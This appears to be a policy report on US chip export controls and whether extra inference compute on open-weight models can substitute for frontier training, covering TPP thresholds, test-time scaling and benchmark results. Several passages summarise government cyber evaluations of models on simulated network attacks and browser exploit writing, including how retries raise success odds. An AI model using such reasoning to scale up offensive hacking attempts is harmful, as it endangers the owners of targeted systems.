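# Chip export controls when inference compute can stand in for frontier AI models

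## What the chip controls restrict, and what inference compute is

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit which artificial intelligence (AI) chips reach China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, announced the first set in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS described them as limits on China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military applications. The controls apply to AI chips, the machines that make them and, since 2024, the special memory they need. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips when their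 makers depend on American technology.

It is disputed whether chip controls can still work. Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their algorithms, enforcement has gaps and a grey market is growing. The doubt is more pressing now that developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and some publish strong models for anyone to download. If a country can take such a model and compensate for its weaknesses by using more computing power when running it, denying that country the chips to build the best models may not achieve much.

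### Training, inference and weights

The AI models in this report are large language models, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Each token depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Inference means running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to get answers. Training compute and inference compute are the computation used for each process.

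As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text, and inference takes about two per weight for each token the model reads or writes. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a training run achieves 40% of that peak, one H100 would need about 480 years to train the model, and 10,000 would need about two and a half weeks. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or about a fifth of a second at one chip's peak speed.

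Test-time scaling means deliberately using more compute during inference. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or makes many attempts from which a program or a person picks the best. OpenAI's o1 model brought the method to wide attention. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that OpenAI's engineers showed the model performed better when it had more time to think. If the imaginary model makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes 100,000 tokens in each, it produces 10 million tokens and uses 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take an H100 about 34 minutes at peak speed. That is ten thousand times as much compute as the short answer used, but only a three-millionth of what the training run used.

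Real chips are slower than this, mostly because of memory. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are often idle until the data arrives. The speed of that reading, called memory bandwidth, therefore often limits how fast a chip can generate text. Operators can reduce the problem, though not eliminate it, by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them.

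Who can run a model depends on who holds its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a programming interface, so it can monitor customers and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, after which anyone with enough chips can run the model, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies. BIS tried to control weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* of January 2025 (the "AI Diffusion Rule"), but the rule covered only the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

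### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needs a number that separates chips that require a license from chips that don't. In its revision of the controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) settled on total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) that the chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. So for most chips one can take the operations per second from the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions, and multiply by the bit length. For the H100:

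989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold is 4,800, which the H100 exceeds more than three times over. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. Chips typically handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

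Data sheets also advertise speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. These are about double the dense speeds, which are the only ones BIS counts. The difference matters when comparing published totals. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses a figure of 4 petaflops (4,000 trillion operations per second) per H100. That is roughly the chip's sparse 8-bit speed and four times the figure used here.

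Buyers could get around a threshold for single chips by buying more chips that each fall just below it. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters (counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes). A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needs a license if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100, at about 814 square millimeters, has a density of roughly 19. The rules also include a lower tier of less powerful chips, which in 2023 sellers could export after notifying BIS, provided it did not object.

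Neither measure includes memory. That is a large omission if inference is the concern, since a chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can score low on TPP and still generate text well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later put controls on certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set ceilings on both TPP and memory bandwidth for the chips China might buy after individual review.

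### Why limit chips in order to limit models

The original reasoning behind the controls was that limiting China's access to chips would limit the models it could train. By 2022 researchers had found scaling laws, regular patterns in which larger training runs yield more capable models. US officials followed this work closely, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). If the pattern held, anyone who wanted a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, would need a very large number of advanced chips. China could not make them in quantity, and the firms that could were within reach of American law or diplomacy.

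Harithas writes that the controls "are not primarily about semiconductors themselves" but about AI. By his figures, GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train, and a single frontier model might take millions by 2030. He doesn't expect the controls to work as a perfect embargo. He argues that smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips can together supply a large training run today, and that the controls are meant to raise the barrier to entry until those chips no longer suffice. The policy therefore depends on training runs continuing to grow.

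The controls officially aim to limit more than training. BIS wrote in 2023 that China sought advanced chips for both the "development and deployment" of AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The uses it feared included the design of weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, cyberattacks and high-tech surveillance. BIS denied that it was protecting American industry and said it was trying to avoid restricting civil trade, but added that China's policy of fusing military and civilian technology made the two hard to tell apart. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the controls more broadly, as limiting Chinese companies' access to computing power for frontier models with both military and civilian purposes.

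Deployment was among the stated worries from early on, but BIS based its 2023 thresholds on training, justifying them as a way to catch chips that were still useful for training advanced models. Venkat Somala objected in *Ban the H20* that controls built this way overlook inference. His example was the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, also described the H20 as optimized for inference and mostly exempt from the controls.

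Defenders of the policy reply that all of these activities consume chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, restated the case in 2026, arguing that training larger models, running more experiments and deploying more powerful systems all depend on large amounts of advanced computing. On this view, the rise of inference compute is a further reason to restrict chips. But the argument does not justify a threshold that measures the wrong property of a chip, and it does not establish how many chips each activity needs.

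### The rules so far

The controls have expanded since 2022, though Morrison Foerster's history of them includes some retreats. Two of the latest steps concern who uses a chip more than where it is. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad needs a license just as its parent does. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network. It wanted to stop buyers from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

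| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the means of making them. |
| October 2023 | BIS introduced TPP and performance density, and extended the license requirement to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad. |
| December 2024 | BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking equipment. |
| January 2025 | BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on closed model weights; in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. |
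| April to August 2025 | The US government halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China by requiring licenses, then reversed itself and agreed to grant them. |
| January 2026 | BIS replaced presumed denial with case-by-case review for chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200. |
| May 2026 | BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered firms need licenses wherever they are located. |
| November 2026 | BIS began to require licenses for chips bound for data centers that give Chinese-headquartered firms more than 12,000,000 TPP of remote access (about 760 H100s), and rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster reports. |

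### Three links in the argument

For inference compute and open-weight models to defeat these controls, three things have to be true together.

Inference compute can stand in for a frontier model only if extra inference can raise an available model, meaning an open-weight model or one trained by the restricted country's own laboratories, to frontier level. The owner of the best model can spend more on inference too, which raises the level to be matched. An older model given a hundred attempts might match a newer one given a single attempt, then fall behind again when both get a hundred. Extra inference also requires a decent model to start from, and someone has to keep training such models, which takes chips.

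The restricted country also needs chips for all this inference, which it might buy legally, make at home, smuggle or rent abroad. Renting was largely unrestricted until recently. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Harithas argues that training depends less on a country's total number of chips than on whether one laboratory can concentrate enough of them. For inference, separate attempts at a problem can run on machines in different cities, so scattered chips that are awkward to train on may still be good enough. That would help China, whose computing infrastructure Somala describes as fragmented.

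The result also has to be enough for whatever the controls are meant to prevent, and much of the disagreement is probably about what that is. One possible aim is to keep a single dangerous capability out of reach, such as help with designing a weapon or finding a flaw in widely used software. Another is to hold back military use, which involves running models day after day in planning, intelligence and weapons. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* focuses on this aim, together with cyber capabilities. The broadest aim is to slow the spread of AI through the whole economy. The uses these aims target need very different amounts of inference. In the example above, one hard problem took 34 minutes on one H100. A hundred million such problems a day would occupy about 2.3 million H100s continuously, even at peak speed. AI Frontiers suggested in 2025 that if progress kept shifting toward inference,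 Chinese firms might go on developing cutting-edge models but struggle to deploy them at scale.

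## How far extra inference can make up for a weaker model

A model behind the frontier can sometimes beat a stronger one if it can use many more tokens. How much of the gap it can close depends on the problem, and above all on whether there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Three ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use extra inference is to have the model write a longer chain of reasoning. A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, so it can't do a long calculation within a single token. If it writes out the intermediate steps, it can read them before choosing the next token and build on them. Developers teach models to do this well through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with known answers and training strengthens the habits that led to correct ones. OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek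 R1 were both trained this way. A chain eventually outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, although software can postpone that by replacing early work with a summary. A longer chain also gives the model more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a model trained to revise its own solutions to mathematics problems did this to about 38% of its correct answers.

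Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times. Because a model picks each token partly at random, the attempts differ. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, it has a chance 1 − p of being wrong, and k independent attempts are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 attempts, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, and a 95% chance in 300. As a rule of thumb, a model with success rate p needs about 3/p attempts to reach a 95% chance.

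| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are only the chances that at least one attempt is right, and someone or something still has to identify it. A set of tests can do that for a computer program, and software such as Lean can do it for a formal proof by checking every step. Where no checker exists, a common substitute is to keep the answer that comes up most often. This method will usually miss a right answer that comes up 1% of the time. If one particular wrong answer comes up 5% of the time, more attempts only make it more certain that a wrong answer is chosen.

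Guided search tries to drop bad attempts before they are finished. A second model estimates how likely each partial solution is to lead to the right answer. The program generates several next steps, keeps those with the highest scores, extends each of them in several ways and scores again. Snell and colleagues trained their scoring model by having the original model finish partial solutions many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. They had first tried training a scorer on solutions by GPT-4, but even simply selecting the answers it scored highest turned up wrong ones.

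Game-playing programs show how much search can help when the scorer is good. According to Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it played without searching ahead, and 5,185 when it searched before each move. The world's best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. But every game of Go has a clear winner, so the scorer could be trained on reliable results. Most questions that people put to a language model have no such clear outcome.

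### What the early experiments found

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, where each project's own tests decide whether a fix works. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 independent attempts. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% and cost $10.80 for the whole set, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the same supporting software, solved 26.7% and cost $51.

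The formula can't be applied to an average success rate, because a model's chances vary from problem to problem and are close to zero for many of them. If each attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem in the set, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, but 44% remained unsolved. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, where equal odds on every problem would have produced 86%. Eight models from the older Pythia family solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

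Brown and colleagues also measured how well right answers can be picked out without a checker. Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems within 100 attempts, and for 98.4% within 10,000. Choosing among those answers by voting or with scoring models improved little with the extra attempts, and the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Snell and colleagues asked whether it is better to train a larger model or to give a small one more compute at inference. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They sampled each problem 2,048 times to measure its difficulty for that model, sorted the problems into five levels, and chose the best way to use inference compute at each level. This matched the performance of plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. They then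 compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered once, allowing both the same total compute for training and inference.

How much extra inference that allows depends on how heavily people use the model. If the larger model has M times as many weights, it needs M times as much compute for training and for every token it writes. The small model can spend the difference on inference, and its inference budget grows by a factor of:

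M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens) × (M − 1)

The factor of 3 reflects that training takes three times as many operations per token as inference. With M = 14, the small model can use about 260 times as much inference if there are about six training tokens for every inference token, but only about 16 times as much if there are 22 inference tokens for every training token. The small model generally won on easy and medium questions when use was light. The larger model tended to win when use was heavy or the questions were hard, and extra inference helped very little on the hardest ones.

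When a country downloads an open-weight model, somebody else has already paid for the training. Extra inference only has to bring that model up to the required level on the chips the country has, even if training a stronger model would be cheaper.

### An exchange rate between training and inference

*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from the research group Epoch AI, repeats a 2023 rule of thumb by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Each technique for trading between training and inference compute can save around one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of either, in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson expected much larger savings on tasks where results are easy to check and failures do no harm, and thought a million times more inference might replace a thousand times more training. They doubted that many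 economically important tasks were like this, but named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, the trade works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the rule with benchmark results for newer models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the best models in one class of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that making up for one order of magnitude less training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but those two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The increase in inference compute may be smaller still, since a smaller model usually uses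 fewer operations per token. The comparison is also rough because it mixes models from different developers and dates.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits scaling laws to training and repeated sampling together. It concludes that a developer who knows the inference budget in advance should train a smaller model on more text than the usual scaling laws recommend.

### Larger budgets for open-weight models

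Open-weight models have improved a great deal since those first experiments, and researchers have kept giving them larger inference budgets. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) varied how many candidate fixes a model wrote for each software problem and how many rounds it spent improving them, then chose among the candidates by vote. DeepSeek-V3 reached 86.8% of Claude's score at a fraction of the cost. Its share of problems with at least one correct candidate was still rising at the largest budgets, so at least part of the remaining gap came from how the candidates were chosen.

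OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison between sizes because they were released on the same day. The larger took nine times as much compute to train. Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every inference budget, but that the value of extra tokens varied a lot between tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents that use software tools, the smaller model gained more. The smaller model's gains tended to be larger on the easier benchmarks.

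The most detailed official tests are in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model works alone and may use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports on GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026. It kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. A full run cost an estimated $46, against about $85 for Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19 per run but did not get as far.

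Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

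If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, twelve runs would give it a 72% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run of the best closed model. At GLM-5.2's price per run, that would cost around $550. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and retrying is unusually easy in the simulation because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real company's network, an attacker may not get another try after the first failure.

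Writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software) should suit repeated sampling better, because an attacker can test each attempt privately on her own copy of the software and see whether it works. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. More attempts would help only if Kimi K3 had some chance of success, and the test doesn't settle whether it does, because a model with a 1 or 2% chance could easily fail all 41 times. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the private security company Irregular, reports a similar result. Kimi K3 made useful progress on the company's hardest set of problems but produced no verified solution.

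### Where the returns flatten

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers the broadest range of tasks, but only for closed models. The researchers, most of them at AISI, ran up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of those runs, a grader told the model whether each answer was right. In the other half, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget to a much larger one.

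| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics, 12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
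| HealthBench (difficult medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software benchmarks already had large budgets, so their small gains are unsurprising. The HealthBench result is more informative, because using over 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a task lets the model search, revise, use tools or check its own work. They also warn that a flat curve may reflect their simple method more than a true limit.

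On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback from a checker on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 without it. Even the 9.3 overstates the gain for a user, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, while a user would have had to choose one. Checkers can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code.

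Models often start repeating answers before they use up their tokens. On FrontierMath, 94% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 6% because it had used up its token budget. The formula for repeated sampling assumes independent attempts, and attempts that repeat the same mistake aren't independent.

Where success keeps rising, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the token budget. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates grow roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so every doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, going from 30% to 60% takes six doublings, or 64 times as many tokens. The cost can still be small. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million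 tokens, and the average run at the higher limit cost around $10. But as the budget grows, the cost per success (total spending divided by the number of successes) falls at first and then rises. By then, much of the extra money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

Dividing the work among many agents also has limits. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, had models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family rebuild programs whose source code they could not see. Teams did better than single agents but cost three to seven times as much, and adding programmers and testers beyond four workers helped little. Cheap models were useful for exploring the program and planning. A strong leader with cheap planners achieved 47.5% of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9% of its extra cost. When cheap models wrote the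 code, the team did worse than the strong model working alone. Because the cheap models helped most by gathering information for a strong model to act on, they would be little help to a country that lacks a strong model.

### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Some governments have tried to identify dangerous models by the compute used to train them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main cases. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Neither has a provision on inference. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights also began at 10²⁶.

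Ord argued in 2025 that inference scaling could break this whole approach. He drew on the same research as Epoch AI's exchange rate and proposed a rule of thumb, in orders of magnitude:

effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is far below any of these lines. With 10,000 times as much inference (four orders of magnitude), it would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, since the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Nobody could afford that much inference for everyday use, but Ord worried that someone might use that much, or even more, on a few important tasks.

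Ord himself cautioned that many techniques for using more inference reach plateaus that extra compute can't overcome without substantial research. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its normal compute might waste most of it. But Ord also thought that laboratories were raising the plateaus quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model.

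Later data suggest limits to how far extra inference can make up for a weaker model. Ruiloba Portilla found that performance plateaued among models from every half-year examined, although on most benchmarks newer models could use more tokens before that happened. The paper concludes that thresholds remain useful but should leave a margin for inference. Ansari repeats a version of Ord's claim, that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given heavy inference may match one trained with 10²⁶, but does not test it. Ruiloba Portilla's science-test comparison covers a difference of one order of magnitude, and extending its rate to two or three assumes that performance does not plateau first.

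Several of Ord's other points favor chip controls, which are not thresholds of this kind. If a model's capability depends on a hundred times more inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Open-weight models become less attractive because users have to pay for the inference that makes them capable. Stolen weights lose value for the same reason, though a later version of the essay, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says only that scaling inference may "somewhat" reduce the value of securing them.

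In Ord's other scenario, which is less favorable to export controls, a laboratory can use inference to make a better model. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero to predict the moves it had found by searching, let it search again from that better starting point, and repeated the cycle nearly 2,000 times by Ord's estimate. In 40 days, its play without search went from random to professional level. If language models can improve in the same way, chips that a country acquired for inference would also help it produce stronger models. Ruiloba Portilla notes that falling inference costs have put the preconditions in place, but that it is impossible to tell from public data whether any laboratory is running such a loop.

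### The leader can spend inference too

In the most striking results from Brown and colleagues and from Snell and colleagues, the stronger model got only one attempt. Suppose both models get the same number of attempts, and the weak one solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the strong one in 10%. With 30 attempts each, their chances of solving it at least once are 26% and 96%, a wider gap than with one attempt. With 300 each, the chances are 95% and almost 100%, and the gap has nearly closed. In this example, the weak model needs about ten times as many attempts to match the strong one, however many the strong one gets. Brown and colleagues saw a similar pattern within model families, where the curves had much the same shape but began at different places, as they would if a weaker model needed a fixed multiple of the stronger one's attempts. All of this requires a reliable checker and a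 weak model with a nonzero chance of success on each attempt.

In measurements on recent models, extra inference tends to narrow the gap between older and newer models when it goes to repeated attempts, and to widen it when it goes to longer ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained less from splitting a fixed budget into ten separate attempts, because they more often succeeded in a single long one. With long budgets, newer models also solve harder problems that older ones rarely or never solve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released up to February 2026, reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. It also found that each generation did better than the one before at the same budget. When AISI raised the limit for all models on its shorter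 cyber tasks twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models as before.

A country that wants to keep up with the leader across the board has a serious problem. If its best models were trained with a tenth of the leader's compute, the exchange rate between training and inference means it needs perhaps 10 to 25 times as much inference per question, and the controls are meant to leave it with fewer chips. It can still use that much inference on a handful of important questions. But if it wants one fixed capability, such as a way into a particular piece of software, the leader's progress hardly matters, because the software doesn't become harder to break unless the leader uses its lead to repair it.

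Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If the trend held for a country under controls, a fourteenfold penalty would disappear in 14 to 20 months. It may not, because part of the saving comes from newer chips, which the controls withhold. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that they previously could not do with any amount of inference.

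Mathematics should be the best case for a developer with a weaker model, since Lean can check proofs mechanically and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Yet the most famous result of 2026 came from a frontier model. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). He had both a better model than outsiders could use and access to a large company's computers. He did not disclose how much computing the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that it was far more than an individual could afford, but gives no figure either.

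Weaker models may be able to do more than people have so far got them to do. Web Directions' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* summarizes an interview with Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. He suggested that GPT-5.5, a model from the spring of 2026, can disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane, if it has enough compute and the right supporting software. The summary doesn't specify how much compute he meant. Anyone who repeats such a result also starts out knowing that the conjecture is false, which the first solver didn't.

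## From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3: how close open-weight models have come

The closer a country's starting model is to the frontier, the less extra inference it needs to catch up. China usually starts from an open-weight model made by one of its own companies. The first of these to alarm US policymakers was R1, which DeepSeek published in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released an early version of o1.

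### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with V3, a general model it had released the month before. In a first experiment, called R1-Zero, it gave V3 no examples of good reasoning. It set problems in mathematics and programming that software could mark, and had the model write a group of answers to each one. In simplified form, a right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The training program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

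advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method only works on problems the model can sometimes solve.

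The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands even though the procedure didn't reward length, because answers in which the model checked its work and tried again were right more often. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 itself DeepSeek added training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before the reinforcement learning, and more training afterwards. R1 performed about as well as o1 by DeepSeek's own measurements.

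| Benchmark | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

In tests by CAISI (2025), R1 scored 72.6% on the science questions, which agreed with DeepSeek's result. On SWE-bench Verified it scored only 25.4%, about half of what DeepSeek had reported. Part of the difference probably comes from CAISI's test conditions, since CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. R1 solved 16.7% of the security puzzles in Cybench. It was much better at answering hard questions than at working through long tasks with tools.

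### The chips and the famous cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same arithmetic speed but less than half the speed in the links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by writing their own communication code, and they did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. They also used a design called mixture of experts, in which the model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

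6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI lists the same figure in its database. It lists GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times as much.

V3's training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and calculated a cost of $5.6 million, which many news reports then mistakenly gave as the cost of R1. DeepSeek later put the additional training for R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. DeepSeek had said that the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. At perhaps $30,000 each, the H800s would cost about $60 million. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s (the generation before the H100) before the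 controls began, and DeepSeek has acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments on smaller models.

### Failed controls or late ones

In a commentary for the Brookings Institution that January, John Villasenor saw DeepSeek's success as a sign of the limits of export controls. He argued that engineers who couldn't get the best chips had learned to do more with weaker ones, and that the controls might be encouraging the innovation they were supposed to slow. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, thought it was too early to judge, because DeepSeek's H800s had been legal to buy and a data center keeps working for years after the supply of new chips stops. Gregory Allen of CSIS blamed the way officials had written and enforced the rules. The October 2022 version covered only chips that had both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and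 kept selling for another year. Smugglers supplied some of the chips that the rules did cover.

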